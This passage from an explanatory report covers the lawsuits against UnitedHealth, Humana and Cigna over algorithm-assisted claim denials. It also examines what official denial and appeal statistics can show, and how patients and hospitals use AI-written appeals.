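UnitedHealth then asked for permission to seek reconsideration. Tunheim refused, but he clarified that the contract claims cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage. The case is therefore narrower than most news coverage suggests. UnitedHealth could win by showing that its physicians made the decisions, even if they were often wrong about what patients needed. The patients could show a breach without proving that each denial was medically wrong, but they would still need to show that the breach harmed them.

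The wording of the promise also creates a difficulty for the patients, because "clinical services staff" plausibly includes the nurses and therapists who work as naviHealth's coordinators, so a coordinator's involvement is not a breach by itself. Tunheim did not have to decide at this stage the harder question of how much attention a physician must give a file before the decision counts as the physician's own.

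### The fight over UnitedHealth's records

In discovery, each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions. UnitedHealth won a pause in discovery in August 2024. A year later, it asked to split discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the cases of the eight named plaintiffs, and UnitedHealth would then ask for judgment in its favor. The patients would get evidence about other members only if the court denied that request.

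In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025), dated September 8, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to let the case proceed in stages. She reasoned that everyone would have to repeat much of the work if UnitedHealth lost the first stage, and that the evidence about the named patients overlapped with the evidence about the wider group. Her decision matters because eight files could not show much of a pattern. It would take records from many patients to show, for example, that coverage tended to end on the predicted date.

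The parties kept arguing about what UnitedHealth had to produce. Elkins settled most of the dispute on March 9, 2026 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The table lists the main items.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Post-acute policies | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | The same for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
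| nH Predict | Documents on its design, goals, expected benefits and use, and the names of those who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | General figures for company value, revenue and profit |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline documents for post-acute coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |
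| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | |
| Investigations | Documents on government inquiries into AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Notices ending coverage | Names and contact details of the staff involved for 300 members | The same for every member, which would involve thousands of staff |

UnitedHealth had wanted to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. Elkins set the cutoff at 2017 instead, so that the patients could compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the tool. She cited the Senate report's figures on UnitedHealthcare's rising denial rate to explain why the older documents were relevant, but she did not find that the tool caused the rise.

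UnitedHealth had produced documents on staff incentives only for medical directors involved in skilled nursing claims. Elkins ordered it to produce them for coordinators too, but agreed with the company that the patients had not justified their request for every naviHealth employee's disciplinary records. The patients' lawyers can now look for evidence of how managers enforced the 1% target.

UnitedHealth won on rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. Elkins accepted Allysia Druga's sworn statement that naviHealth does not use the tool for either, because the patients had offered no evidence against it. The notes to the 2022 presentation in the Senate report suggest otherwise, but Elkins did not discuss them. These facilities account for roughly 40% of the increase in UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials between 2019 and 2022, so the documents will not explain a large part of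 that increase.

Elkins gave the company 21 days. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that she later moved the deadline from March 30 to April 29, after UnitedHealth said it was struggling to collect records going back nearly nine years. In May, she granted the company's request for another short extension in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). Documents produced in discovery go to the opposing lawyers, and the public generally sees them only if a party files them openly in court or uses them at trial.

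### Proving the case without the source code

Elkins held that the code, data, rules and guidelines behind nH Predict were not relevant to the contract claims. She was probably right on the question of who made the decisions, since lawyers can check the predictions against individual patients' files and question the staff involved.

A jury could conclude, without seeing any code, that the physicians were approving the tool's answer if the notices for most of the 300 members fell on the predicted date, the physicians' reasons barely mentioned the patients' charts, and managers had told staff not to depart from the tool. Timing alone would not be enough to support that conclusion, since coordinators also used the tool to schedule reviews. The jury could reach the opposite conclusion if physicians regularly approved longer stays and gave reasons specific to the patient.

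Proving that the tool was inaccurate or biased would be much harder. Experts could compare predicted stays with actual ones, but UnitedHealthcare's decisions ended some of those stays. If coverage stops on day 17 because the tool predicted 17 days, the prediction looks accurate.

To get around this, an expert would want the past cases that the tool draws on. They might show how many earlier patients left because their money or coverage ran out, the problem that Ziad Obermeyer raised. The expert would also need a working copy of the model to change one detail at a time, such as whether a patient lives alone, and see how the estimate changes. Without the underlying guidelines, it is difficult to check whether the tool's assumptions fit Medicare's coverage criteria.

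The patients may still learn something about nH Predict's accuracy, because Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce all documents that analyze or discuss the tool, which should include any internal tests of its predictions.

### Overpayment and the filed-rate defense

The patients' lawyers have two ways of calculating damages. One would compensate members for losses from the alleged breach, which could include the nursing home bills the Lokken family paid. The other treats the breach as a defect in the insurance itself. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members paid for a plan with a promised review process and would have paid less if they had known UnitedHealth would use nH Predict instead. It calls the difference a "price premium."

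If experts put the difference at $2 a month, a million members would have overpaid $24 million in a year. On this theory, someone could have a loss without ever needing a nursing home. The theory is also attractive in a class action because it can be argued without an examination of every patient's medical records. But experts have to find a credible figure for the difference, which is harder because many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond the one for Medicare itself. The lawyers asked for the bids that UnitedHealth submits to CMS because those show how each plan's price is calculated.

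UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars customers from suing to recover part of a price that a company properly filed with a regulator, because the court would in effect be setting a different price. The company told the patients' lawyers about this defense in May 2026 and on August 10 asked the court for permission to add it (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants’ Motion to Amend*, 2026).

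The patients objected that UnitedHealth had known about the overpayment theory since the original complaint and had missed its deadline by over a year. They also cited the same Minnesota court's 2023 decision in a case against another insurer, Illinois Farmers. The court held then that the doctrine did not bar claims over a practice the company had not disclosed to the regulator. If the court applies the same reasoning here, its ruling could depend heavily on what UnitedHealth told CMS about its use of nH Predict.

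Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to raise the defense after a hearing on September 1, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She did not decide whether the defense succeeds. If it defeats the overpayment theory, the patients could still seek compensation for individual losses, but doing so as a group would be harder.

### Barrows v. Humana

Humana members brought a similar suit in federal court in Kentucky on December 12, 2023. They allege that Humana, through naviHealth, used nH Predict as the main factor in deciding how much post-acute care to cover, and that naviHealth made its staff follow the tool's output. Humana calls this "categorically false" in the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025). The company says that physicians made every denial using only Medicare's criteria, and that nH Predict was never used for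 at least one of the five named plaintiffs.

On August 15, 2025, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky allowed four of the patients' seven claims against Humana to proceed: breach of contract, breach of the implied covenant, unjust enrichment and fraud (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). According to Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the patients had already conceded that federal law preempted three of their claims.

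The judge's reasoning was close to Tunheim's. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Judge: Humana Must Face Some Claims In AI Benefits Processing Case* (2025), reports that the claims survived because they mostly concern whether the contract permits AI in claims review, not the benefit decisions. But Tunheim dismissed the unjust enrichment claim against UnitedHealth, while the Kentucky court kept the one against Humana.

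Humana has a serious argument against both rulings. Its *Defendant's Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) contends that Tunheim misapplied his own test, because a dispute over the Evidence of Coverage concerns the same subject matter as the Medicare Act. Federal rules govern what insurers must put in that document, so it is less like a private agreement than an ordinary contract is. The patients can reply that requiring a company to keep its promise adds no new state standard. Humana has reserved the point for appeal, and if the patients lose there, the case could end regardless of what the evidence shows about nH Predict.

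The planned discovery would help answer the factual question. The subjects both sides intended to investigate included nH Predict's outputs for the plaintiffs and other members, the number of denials in cases where reviewers used the tool, and the financial effect of hiring naviHealth. Each side kept the right to object, so Humana may not hand over all of this.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Cigna members sued in federal court in California in 2023 over PxDx, the fixed set of rules that matches procedures to diagnoses. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they say they are challenging doctors' use of PxDx to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. Their legal claims rely mainly on ERISA, the federal law on employer plans, so the Medicare Act's preemption clause is not the obstacle it was for the UnitedHealth and Humana patients.

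InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes another group of members whose underlying complaint is still about human judgment. They allege that Cigna's policies promised decisions by a medical director, but that the directors did not review claims. Cigna says the suits rest on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

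Both sides accept that Cigna's doctors signed off on the denials, but they dispute whether signing a batch of claims counts as a medical review. The members could make much of their case from Cigna's policies, its list of procedures and diagnoses, and logs of how long doctors spent on claims, without having to explain a predictive model to a jury.

The court let enough of the case continue in March 2025 for discovery to begin. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers had started questioning Cigna's witnesses under oath and were coordinating with the lawyers in *Snyder v. Cigna*, a Connecticut class action over the same process. The number of named plaintiffs had fallen from six in May 2025 to two, and neither was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

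### Class certification and the timetable

All three suits are proposed class actions. Before a few patients can represent everyone else, a judge must find that the members' claims have enough in common and certify the class. Certification could decide the practical outcome of the cases, because one member with a few weeks of nursing home bills could rarely afford to fight over AI design documents, while a certified class would expose an insurer to claims from a very large number of people.

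Humana argues that the case is unsuitable as a class action because a court would have to study each person's medical records and nH Predict output. It says the court would also have to determine whether each person relied on the company's statements to decide the fraud claim. The patients' best answer is that Humana made the same promise to everyone and used the same review system.

Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reports that a different Minnesota federal judge refused to certify a class in another case, against UMR, a UnitedHealth company that administers claims. The patients' expert had tried to infer from claims data who had received HIV prevention services, and the judge found the method unreliable. The *Lokken* patients may have an easier time identifying class members if naviHealth kept a record of each nH Predict report, but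 they would still have to show that the tool affected the decisions.

The table gives the latest known dates. The *Lokken* dates come from the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), which the US District Court for the District of Minnesota issued in May. The *Barrows* dates come from the *Order* (2026) that the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky issued in July. The parties in *Kisting-Leung* proposed the class certification dates shown for that case in August, which would extend the previous deadline for the motion by two weeks.

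| Case | Patients' class motion due | Insurer's response due | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lokken* (UnitedHealth) | December 31, 2026 | March 4, 2027 | Ready by about December 6, 2027 |
| *Barrows* (Humana) | October 15, 2026 | January 13, 2027 | No date |
| *Kisting-Leung* (Cigna) | October 29, 2026 (proposed) | January 11, 2027 (proposed) | November 30, 2027 |

The *Lokken* dates have probably been postponed. On September 1, Elkins moved the deadline for the patients' expert reports from September 14 to October 14 and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. The docket kept by Georgetown Law lists a new scheduling order on September 18. The case had already fallen behind the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2025), which set a deadline of September 18, 2026 for the class motion.

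These delays are hard on elderly plaintiffs. In July 2026, lawyers asked the court to replace William Hull with the executors of his estate (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026). Estates now stand in for five of the eight patients named in the suit.

### The Labor Department's case against UMR

The federal government can sue over an employer plan without having a class certified. In July 2023, the Labor Department sued UMR, which administers self-funded employer plans, in federal court in Wisconsin under ERISA. The department accused UMR of denying two kinds of claims in bulk.

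The first kind was for emergency room visits. The plans were supposed to cover a visit if a person with ordinary medical knowledge would have thought it was an emergency. The department alleged that UMR instead denied claims based on diagnosis codes. For example, someone who goes to the hospital with crushing chest pain may be diagnosed with heartburn. The bill would then carry the code for heartburn, even though the plan should cover the visit because the patient had reason to fear an emergency.

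The second kind of claim was for urine drug tests. According to the department, UMR denied all of them for about three years without checking whether each test was medically necessary.

The case settled before these allegations could be tested at trial. It involved simple rules applied to codes, with no need for a predictive model. The department objected that UMR had skipped the individual judgment the plans required, which is also the main complaint against Cigna.

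## What official counts of denials and appeals can and cannot show

Official counts of denials and appeals cover whole insurance markets. They show that insurers deny millions of requests a year, that patients appeal few of those denials, and that most appeals in Medicare Advantage succeed. They can't show how many denials were wrong, and none of them records whether software played a part in the decision.

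### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). About 73% of the denials were complete refusals. In the rest, the insurer approved part of the request, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions. The table also includes KFF's figures for 2022, from a release carried by Publicnow (2024), and for 2023, from a summary by the American Hospital Association (2025).

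| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 46 million | 49.8 million | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or part | 3.4 million (7.4%) | 3.2 million (6.4%) | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Share of denials appealed | 9.9% | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Share of appealed denials overturned in full or part | 83.2% | 81.7% | 80.7% |

Comparing insurers by denial rate can mislead. UnitedHealth had the highest rate in 2024 (12.8%) and Elevance the lowest (4.2%), but Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one. Both therefore issued about 13 denials per 100 members, as did Humana, while Centene issued about 36. An insurer can have a low denial rate because it requires prior authorization for many routine services that it almost always approves.

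Traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for only a few services, many of them prone to overuse, and CMS denied 22.9% of those requests in fiscal year 2024. In 2022, only 28.7% of appeals against such denials succeeded. The mix of services matters, but CMS does not collect the Medicare Advantage figures by service, so nobody can use them to compare services such as nursing home stays and MRI scans.

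### Marketplace plans

The figures for Affordable Care Act plans on HealthCare.gov cover bills for care that patients have already received. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied about 85 million of 451 million in-network claims, or 19%. Insurers' denial rates ranged from 3% to 36%. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. About 4% of the upheld denials went to external review.

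Medical necessity made up 5% of the reasons insurers gave for in-network denials. Administrative problems made up 25%, excluded services 13%, and a missing authorization or referral 9%. The largest category, at 36%, was "other." These are shares of reasons rather than claims, because an insurer can give several reasons for one claim. Still, they suggest that arguments over a patient's medical condition, which dominate the lawsuits, are a small part of marketplace denials.

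Some of the 85 million denials cost nobody anything in the end. If a provider files a new claim instead of correcting the denied one, the original still counts as a denial even when the insurer pays the new claim.

### The first public prior authorization reports

In 2026, a new federal rule required insurers in several markets to post prior authorization figures on their websites for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures reported by 14 large insurers.

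| Market | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The Medicare Advantage denial rates of 7.7% for 2024 and 12% for 2025 aren't directly comparable. The 2025 figure covers only six large insurers, and KFF weighted them by membership rather than by number of requests. For example, if two insurers had equal membership, one with UnitedHealth's 2024 figures and the other with Elevance's, their average denial rate would be 8.5% weighted by membership but 6.4% weighted by requests. UnitedHealth reported a higher denial rate for 2025 (17% of standard requests), but its 2024 rate included urgent requests, so those two rates aren't directly comparable either.

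Overturn rates also depend on how insurers handle appeals. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic outside review gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look closely at first appeals. That may explain why they reverse more denials at this stage than insurers in the other two markets do. An insurer that upheld bad denials would have a lower overturn rate than one that reversed them, and would look better as a result.

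The rule requires insurers to post only percentages, not the number of requests or appeals. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appealed denials may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none. The reports are also hard to find. KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* notes that there is no consistent place to look for them on insurers' websites, and KFF could not find the one for CVS's marketplace plans.

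### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate covers only the denials that somebody appealed. Let *a* be the share of denials appealed and *o* the share of those overturned, and suppose for now that every appeal decision is correct. Then *a* × *o* of all denials are known to be wrong, and nobody has checked the 1 − *a* that were not appealed. The true share of wrong denials can be anywhere from *a* × *o*, if all the unappealed denials were right, to *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*), if all of them were wrong.

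In Medicare Advantage in 2023, about 12% of denials were appealed and about 80% of those were overturned, so about 9.6% of all denials were shown on appeal to be wrong. The other 88% were not appealed, so the true share of wrong denials could be as high as about 97.6%.

| Figures used | Appealed | Overturned | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage 2023, rounded | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
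| Medicare Advantage 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Marketplace 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| *Lokken* complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |

Even these ranges are too narrow if some appeal decisions are wrong. Dolores Millam, for example, lost before an outside reviewer and then won before a judge. A reversal also may not mean that the denial was wrong. If a doctor leaves out a test result and sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse the first request and to approve the second. KFF points out that missing documents could explain some reversals, though the patient waits longer for care whether or not the denial was right.

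### The "90% error rate"

The figures in the *Lokken* case also describe different things. The patients' original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) takes the 0.2% appeal rate from KFF's analysis of marketplace plans in 2021. That analysis concerned bills for care already provided, not Medicare Advantage decisions about post-acute care.

The complaint gives no source for its claim that over 90% of denials are reversed. It says this "upon information and belief," the usual legal wording for something the lawyers believe but can't yet prove. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) adds that over 80% of prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal, which is close to KFF's figure for all Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group denies that either figure describes its own denials and says the 90% appears to relate to market-wide data.

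Even if both numbers were right for nH Predict, the range in the table would leave the tool's error rate almost completely unknown.

### The inspector general's sample

Reviewing a random sample of denials, appealed or not, avoids this problem. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022).

The office asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which together covered nearly 80% of the program's members, for every denial they issued from June 1 to 7, 2019. From about 283,000 denials, it drew 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay a bill. It then dropped 70 cases that weren't real coverage decisions, such as duplicate bills, leaving 247 prior authorization refusals and 183 payment refusals.

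Coding experts compared each case with Medicare's rules and, for bills, with the insurer's own billing rules. If a case depended on medical necessity, a physician read the records. If that physician thought the care was necessary or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three physicians had to agree on the answer.

The reviewers concluded that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. In one case, the insurer had refused a patient with a broken femur a place in a rehabilitation hospital because it thought a nursing facility or home care would do. The reviewers disagreed, partly because the patient was also recovering from pneumonia and needed a doctor's supervision. Of the payment denials, 18% were for claims that met both sets of rules.

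In 2019, insurers overturned more than 80% of the prior authorization denials that patients or providers appealed. If those denials had been typical, the reviewers should have found an error rate of around 80% instead of 13%. People evidently appeal stronger cases than average, or win by sending better paperwork, or both.

After three months, insurers had still left most of their wrong prior authorization denials in place. Only 3% of all prior authorization denials were wrong and had been reversed, while about 10% were wrong and still in force. Insurers reversed every wrong prior authorization denial in the sample that someone appealed, which suggests that the appeals system's main weakness was that few people used it.

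If the sampled week was typical, these insurers wrongly refused about 85,000 prior authorization requests and about 1.5 million payment requests in 2019. Payment denials are far more common, but recent official counts mostly omit them. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 56.2 million payment requests and 1.5 million prior authorization requests. The next year, CMS stopped collecting figures on payment requests from in-network providers.

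The 13% is the best available estimate, but a simple random sample of 247 cases would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The reviewers could judge only the records that insurers gave them. In several cases, the inspector general also could not say whether the insurer had broken a rule. For example, one insurer had required an X-ray before a CT scan, which traditional Medicare does not, and CMS's guidance at the time was unclear about whether insurers could add such conditions. Most importantly, the sample is from 2019, and nobody has published a comparable one from the years since insurers began using LLMs.

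### Who appeals

Some people decide not to appeal because their cases are weak, but many seem to have other reasons. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The share was 34% among people with marketplace plans and 58% among those with Medicare. Miranda Yaver, a health policy professor, surveyed 1,320 adults. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, she reports that many people who received denials underestimated their chance of winning an appeal, which made them less inclined to file one.

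Appeals also vary with income. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes a study by Michal Horný, Alex Hoagland and colleagues. They examined 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019, all for preventive care or services that patients can shop around for. Patients with household incomes under $50,000, or their providers, were less likely to contest a denial than those with higher incomes, and less likely to succeed when they did. Education made no measurable difference. Horný suspects that people in low-paid jobs can't spend hours on the phone with an insurer.

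About 25% of the denials in that study were contested, according to the trade magazine OR Manager (2025), compared with 0.3% in the marketplace data. The study counted claims that providers corrected and resubmitted, while the marketplace figure covers only formal appeals. The researchers could not tell whether the patient or the provider had contested a denial, so some of the income gap may reflect clinics with too few billing staff.

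There is less evidence on how health affects appeals. In the Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A* (2026), Yaver says that sicker patients and members of minorities are less likely to win appeals because the process takes so much effort and knowledge. Horný's team found that minority patients contested fewer denials but won more often when they did. The results may differ because Yaver asked people about all kinds of care, while Horný's team used billing records for a narrower set of services. Neither study shows whether sick people file fewer appeals.

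These gaps make it risky to assume that unappealed denials are justified. If people give up because they are poor, ill or misinformed, some of the strongest cases never reach a reviewer. Cheap help with writing appeals could therefore matter most to people who don't appeal now, provided they learn that they can.

### Automated decisions and AI-written appeals

None of these series separates automated decisions from human ones. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Stanford Health Policy notes that without such figures, the public can't tell whether AI has made insurance decisions better or worse.

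The inspector general's case files come closest to showing what software did, and they involve ordinary programming mistakes. One insurer's system picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist, which made the therapist look out-of-network. The insurer said the same error may have affected 163 other claims. Most of the incorrect payment denials in the sample came from system errors like this or from human reviewers' oversights.

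The counts also show no clear surge in appeals since LLMs became widely available in late 2022. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed had already risen from 7.5% in 2019 to 9.9% in 2022. It reached 11.7% in 2023 and then stayed level. Appeals grew by about a quarter in 2024, from roughly 374,000 to 470,000, but only because insurers issued more denials. In marketplace plans, the appeal rate rose from 0.2% in 2021 to about 0.3% in 2024, though the group of insurers reporting changed over that time.

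These figures stop in 2024, too early to rule out an effect of AI on appeals. Even in 2026, only a minority of the health systems in Asser's poll used AI for clinical appeals. The reports that insurers posted for 2025 omit the number of appeals. Later counts may show a rise, but not how much of it was due to AI, because insurers don't report whether the writer of an appeal used it.

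## AI-written appeals in use by patients and providers

Most of the evidence on AI-written appeals comes from the companies that provide the tools. Services for patients report winning 70% to 85% of their cases. It is unclear how much the AI contributes to that success, because the services choose their cases and many appeals written without AI also succeed.

### From denial letter to appeal

Suppose an insurer refuses to cover an MRI scan of a man's knee because he has not had an X-ray first. He uploads a photo of the denial letter to an appeal service. The software turns the image into text, and an LLM picks out the insurer's reason, the part of the plan it relies on and the deadline for an appeal. GetMyYes' *Health Insurance Appeal Help, Step by Step*, the website of one such service, shows this with a fictional letter in which the insurer writes that a service was "not certified" under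 Section 4.2 of the plan, which means the plan required approval in advance and nobody asked for it.

The insurer's reason for denying a claim determines which evidence will help. If nobody requested approval, medical studies won't help. The man with the bad knee has to show that an X-ray would not be useful in his case, so the tool looks up the plan's terms, the insurer's policy on knee scans, clinical guidelines and earlier rulings. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives an example from Time magazine: if a California regulator has overturned a similar denial, the tool can reuse the regulator's reasoning. The ruling would not bind the man's insurer, but it shows that the argument has succeeded before.

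He can also ask for his claim file, which may include the reviewer's notes and recordings of phone calls. According to ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim*, most people who receive a denial have a right to this file, and the insurer should send it within 30 days. That is soon enough for someone with 180 days to appeal, but too late for a nursing home patient whose coverage ends in two days.

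The tool then compares the insurer's criteria with the man's symptoms, test results and past treatments. If something is missing, he can ask his doctor for a supporting letter before the LLM drafts the appeal. Claimable, one of the larger services, also asks patients how the illness affects their daily lives and puts their answers in the letter. Veigulis explains in *Revealed* that the company's AI models write the draft, other models check it for errors, and the patient reads the result. Staff step in if there is a problem.

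Claimable sends the finished letter to the insurer, while GetMyYes leaves that to the patient. Someone also has to keep track of the dates, including the deadline for external review if the insurer rejects the appeal.

### Who pays for the patient services

Claimable charges patients $50, whether they win or lose. Its chief executive, the physician Warris Bokhari, told Holt in *THCB Spotlight* that the company mostly handles medication denials. By April 2026 it covered 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. It had also signed contracts with four drugmakers, which gain a sale when an insurer agrees to pay for a prescription. One early investor said selling to patients alone would not work at scale.

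Fight Health Insurance is free for patients. Weissmann's *Fight Health Insurance* (2024) reports that Holden Karau, a software engineer, built the tool on nights and weekends for about $10,000. She trained its model on thousands of published decisions from California's independent medical reviews, which give the diagnosis, the treatment and the reviewer's reasoning. Users can choose from several draft appeals and edit them. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the Patients* (2025) reports that the company makes its money from a professional version, sold to medical practices, health systems and drugmakers.

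Counterforce Health, a North Carolina nonprofit that relies on grants and donations, is free for patients. Clinics also use it. Its software searches the patient's policy for the best argument, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025). Sheer Health, which combines AI with human staff, answers questions about bills and coverage for free and handles the whole appeal for $40 a month or a share of the money it recovers.

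Drugmakers' money could affect which patients get help. A drugmaker has a reason to pay for appeals about its own product, but it gains nothing if the woman with the hip fracture gets another week of rehabilitation. Bokhari says he has helped with rehabilitation denials himself, but they are not among Claimable's usual cases. He also says Claimable turned away a drugmaker whose expensive product was barely better than a steroid.

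### Stephanie Nixdorf's appeal

NBC News' *AI is helping patients fight insurance company denials* describes one of the best-documented cases. Stephanie Nixdorf, of North Carolina, had advanced melanoma. Immunotherapy helped, but it gave her crippling arthritis, and in early 2024 her doctors prescribed infliximab.

Her insurer, Premera Blue Cross, refused three times and gave a different reason each time. In February it said the drug was not medically necessary. In June it called the drug "investigational or experimental," although a standard reference for cancer doctors recommends it for inflammatory arthritis. In July it said the Food and Drug Administration had not approved the drug. It presumably meant for her condition, since the agency has approved the drug for other kinds of arthritis.

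Her husband, Jason, asked Premera for its records. They showed that the doctor who had discussed the case on Premera's behalf specialized in internal medicine and had no expertise in cancer or inflammatory arthritis. Jason then happened to meet one of Claimable's founders. The company's website was not yet running, so Bokhari offered to help write the appeal with the system his team had built.

The 23-page letter argued that Premera's own policy required it to cover infliximab. In mid-September, Nixdorf sent it to Premera's chief executive and top lawyer, with copies to the state's governor and attorney general and three federal agencies. Premera approved the drug two days later and apologized. It told NBC News that it had misapplied a policy and assigned the case to the wrong kind of specialist. Jason said the nine-month delay had done his wife permanent damage.

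The AI may have helped find the policy that won the case, but a careful person could have found it too. Nixdorf also had a doctor's help with the letter and sent it to people who could embarrass the company. Premera had made a mistake that it was willing to admit once someone senior looked at the case.

Other successful appeals also involved publicity or official pressure. In one Claimable case, the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, an investor in the company, emailed the chief executive of the patient's employer and posted about the dispute on LinkedIn. The insurer gave way within a day, according to Awesome Capital's *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026), a repost of a Becker's Hospital Review article. *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* (Potter, 2026) describes a man who won approval for surgery after sending an 11-page appeal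 to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive.

A persuasive letter can fail to address the cause of a denial. Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old in Florida, learned two days before back surgery that his insurer would not cover it. His doctor's appeal failed, and so did a letter he wrote with a chatbot. Sheer Health then found a coding error in his medical records, and the insurer approved the surgery about three weeks later, according to Stateline's *AI vs. AI*.

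### Tools that contest denials in bulk

Bokhari estimates that providers file about 75% of all appeals, so tools for hospitals could have a larger effect than those for patients. One such tool, SmarterDx's *SmarterDenials*, searches the patient's record for evidence that contradicts the denial and drafts a letter citing the record and the coding rules. Hospital staff edit the letter and send it. The tool handles medical-necessity denials as well as downgrades, in which the insurer pays for a less serious diagnosis than the hospital billed.

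SmarterDx reports an average overturn rate of 36% and an average of $4,600 recovered per appeal. It has processed over 57,000 denials worth about $345 million, or roughly $6,000 each. The company does not say whether the $4,600 is an average over all appeals or only the successful ones. The latter is more likely, because otherwise hospitals would be recovering about three quarters of the money at stake while winning only about a third of their appeals. In that case, filing an appeal brings in about $1,700 on average, which is still a good return on a letter that takes minutes to produce.

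Smaller providers also use these tools. Renew Wellness, a chain of physiotherapy clinics, told Healthcare Brew (*The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun*) that software had cut work on authorization requests and appeals from hours to minutes.

A success rate of 36% is well below Claimable's, but it can still bring a large benefit if software lets a hospital appeal more denials. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 denials and has enough staff to appeal only the 200 strongest. If it wins 70% of those, it reverses 140 denials. If software lets it appeal all 1,000 and it wins 36%, it reverses 360.

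### What the success rates leave out

The table gives the services' own figures and, where available, the number of cases. Claimable's early figures come from its launch announcement (Claimable) and IBTimes UK's *Claimable*. Counterforce's figures come from ABC11's *RTP-based company using AI to fight health insurance denials*.

| Service | Reported success rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claimable, pilot | 80% | — |
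| Claimable, early appeals | Over 85% | "Hundreds" |
| Claimable, 2026 | About 74% | About 4,000 patients |
| Counterforce Health | 70% | — |
| SmarterDenials, average | 36% | Over 57,000 denials processed, not all necessarily appealed |
| SmarterDenials, one hospital client | 91% | — |

Even the figure for 4,000 patients is hard to interpret, because Claimable could be basing the rate on everyone who paid, everyone who filed an appeal, or everyone who got an answer. People who gave up partway would lower the rate only if it was based on everyone who paid.

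Bokhari compares Claimable's 74% success rate on appeals with an average of 44%, which he takes from KFF. That average appears to be KFF's 2023 figure for marketplace plans, which covers bills for care that patients had already received, while Claimable mostly contests refusals to cover drugs. In Medicare Advantage, 80.7% of appeals against prior authorization denials succeeded in 2024, about seven percentage points more than Claimable's rate.

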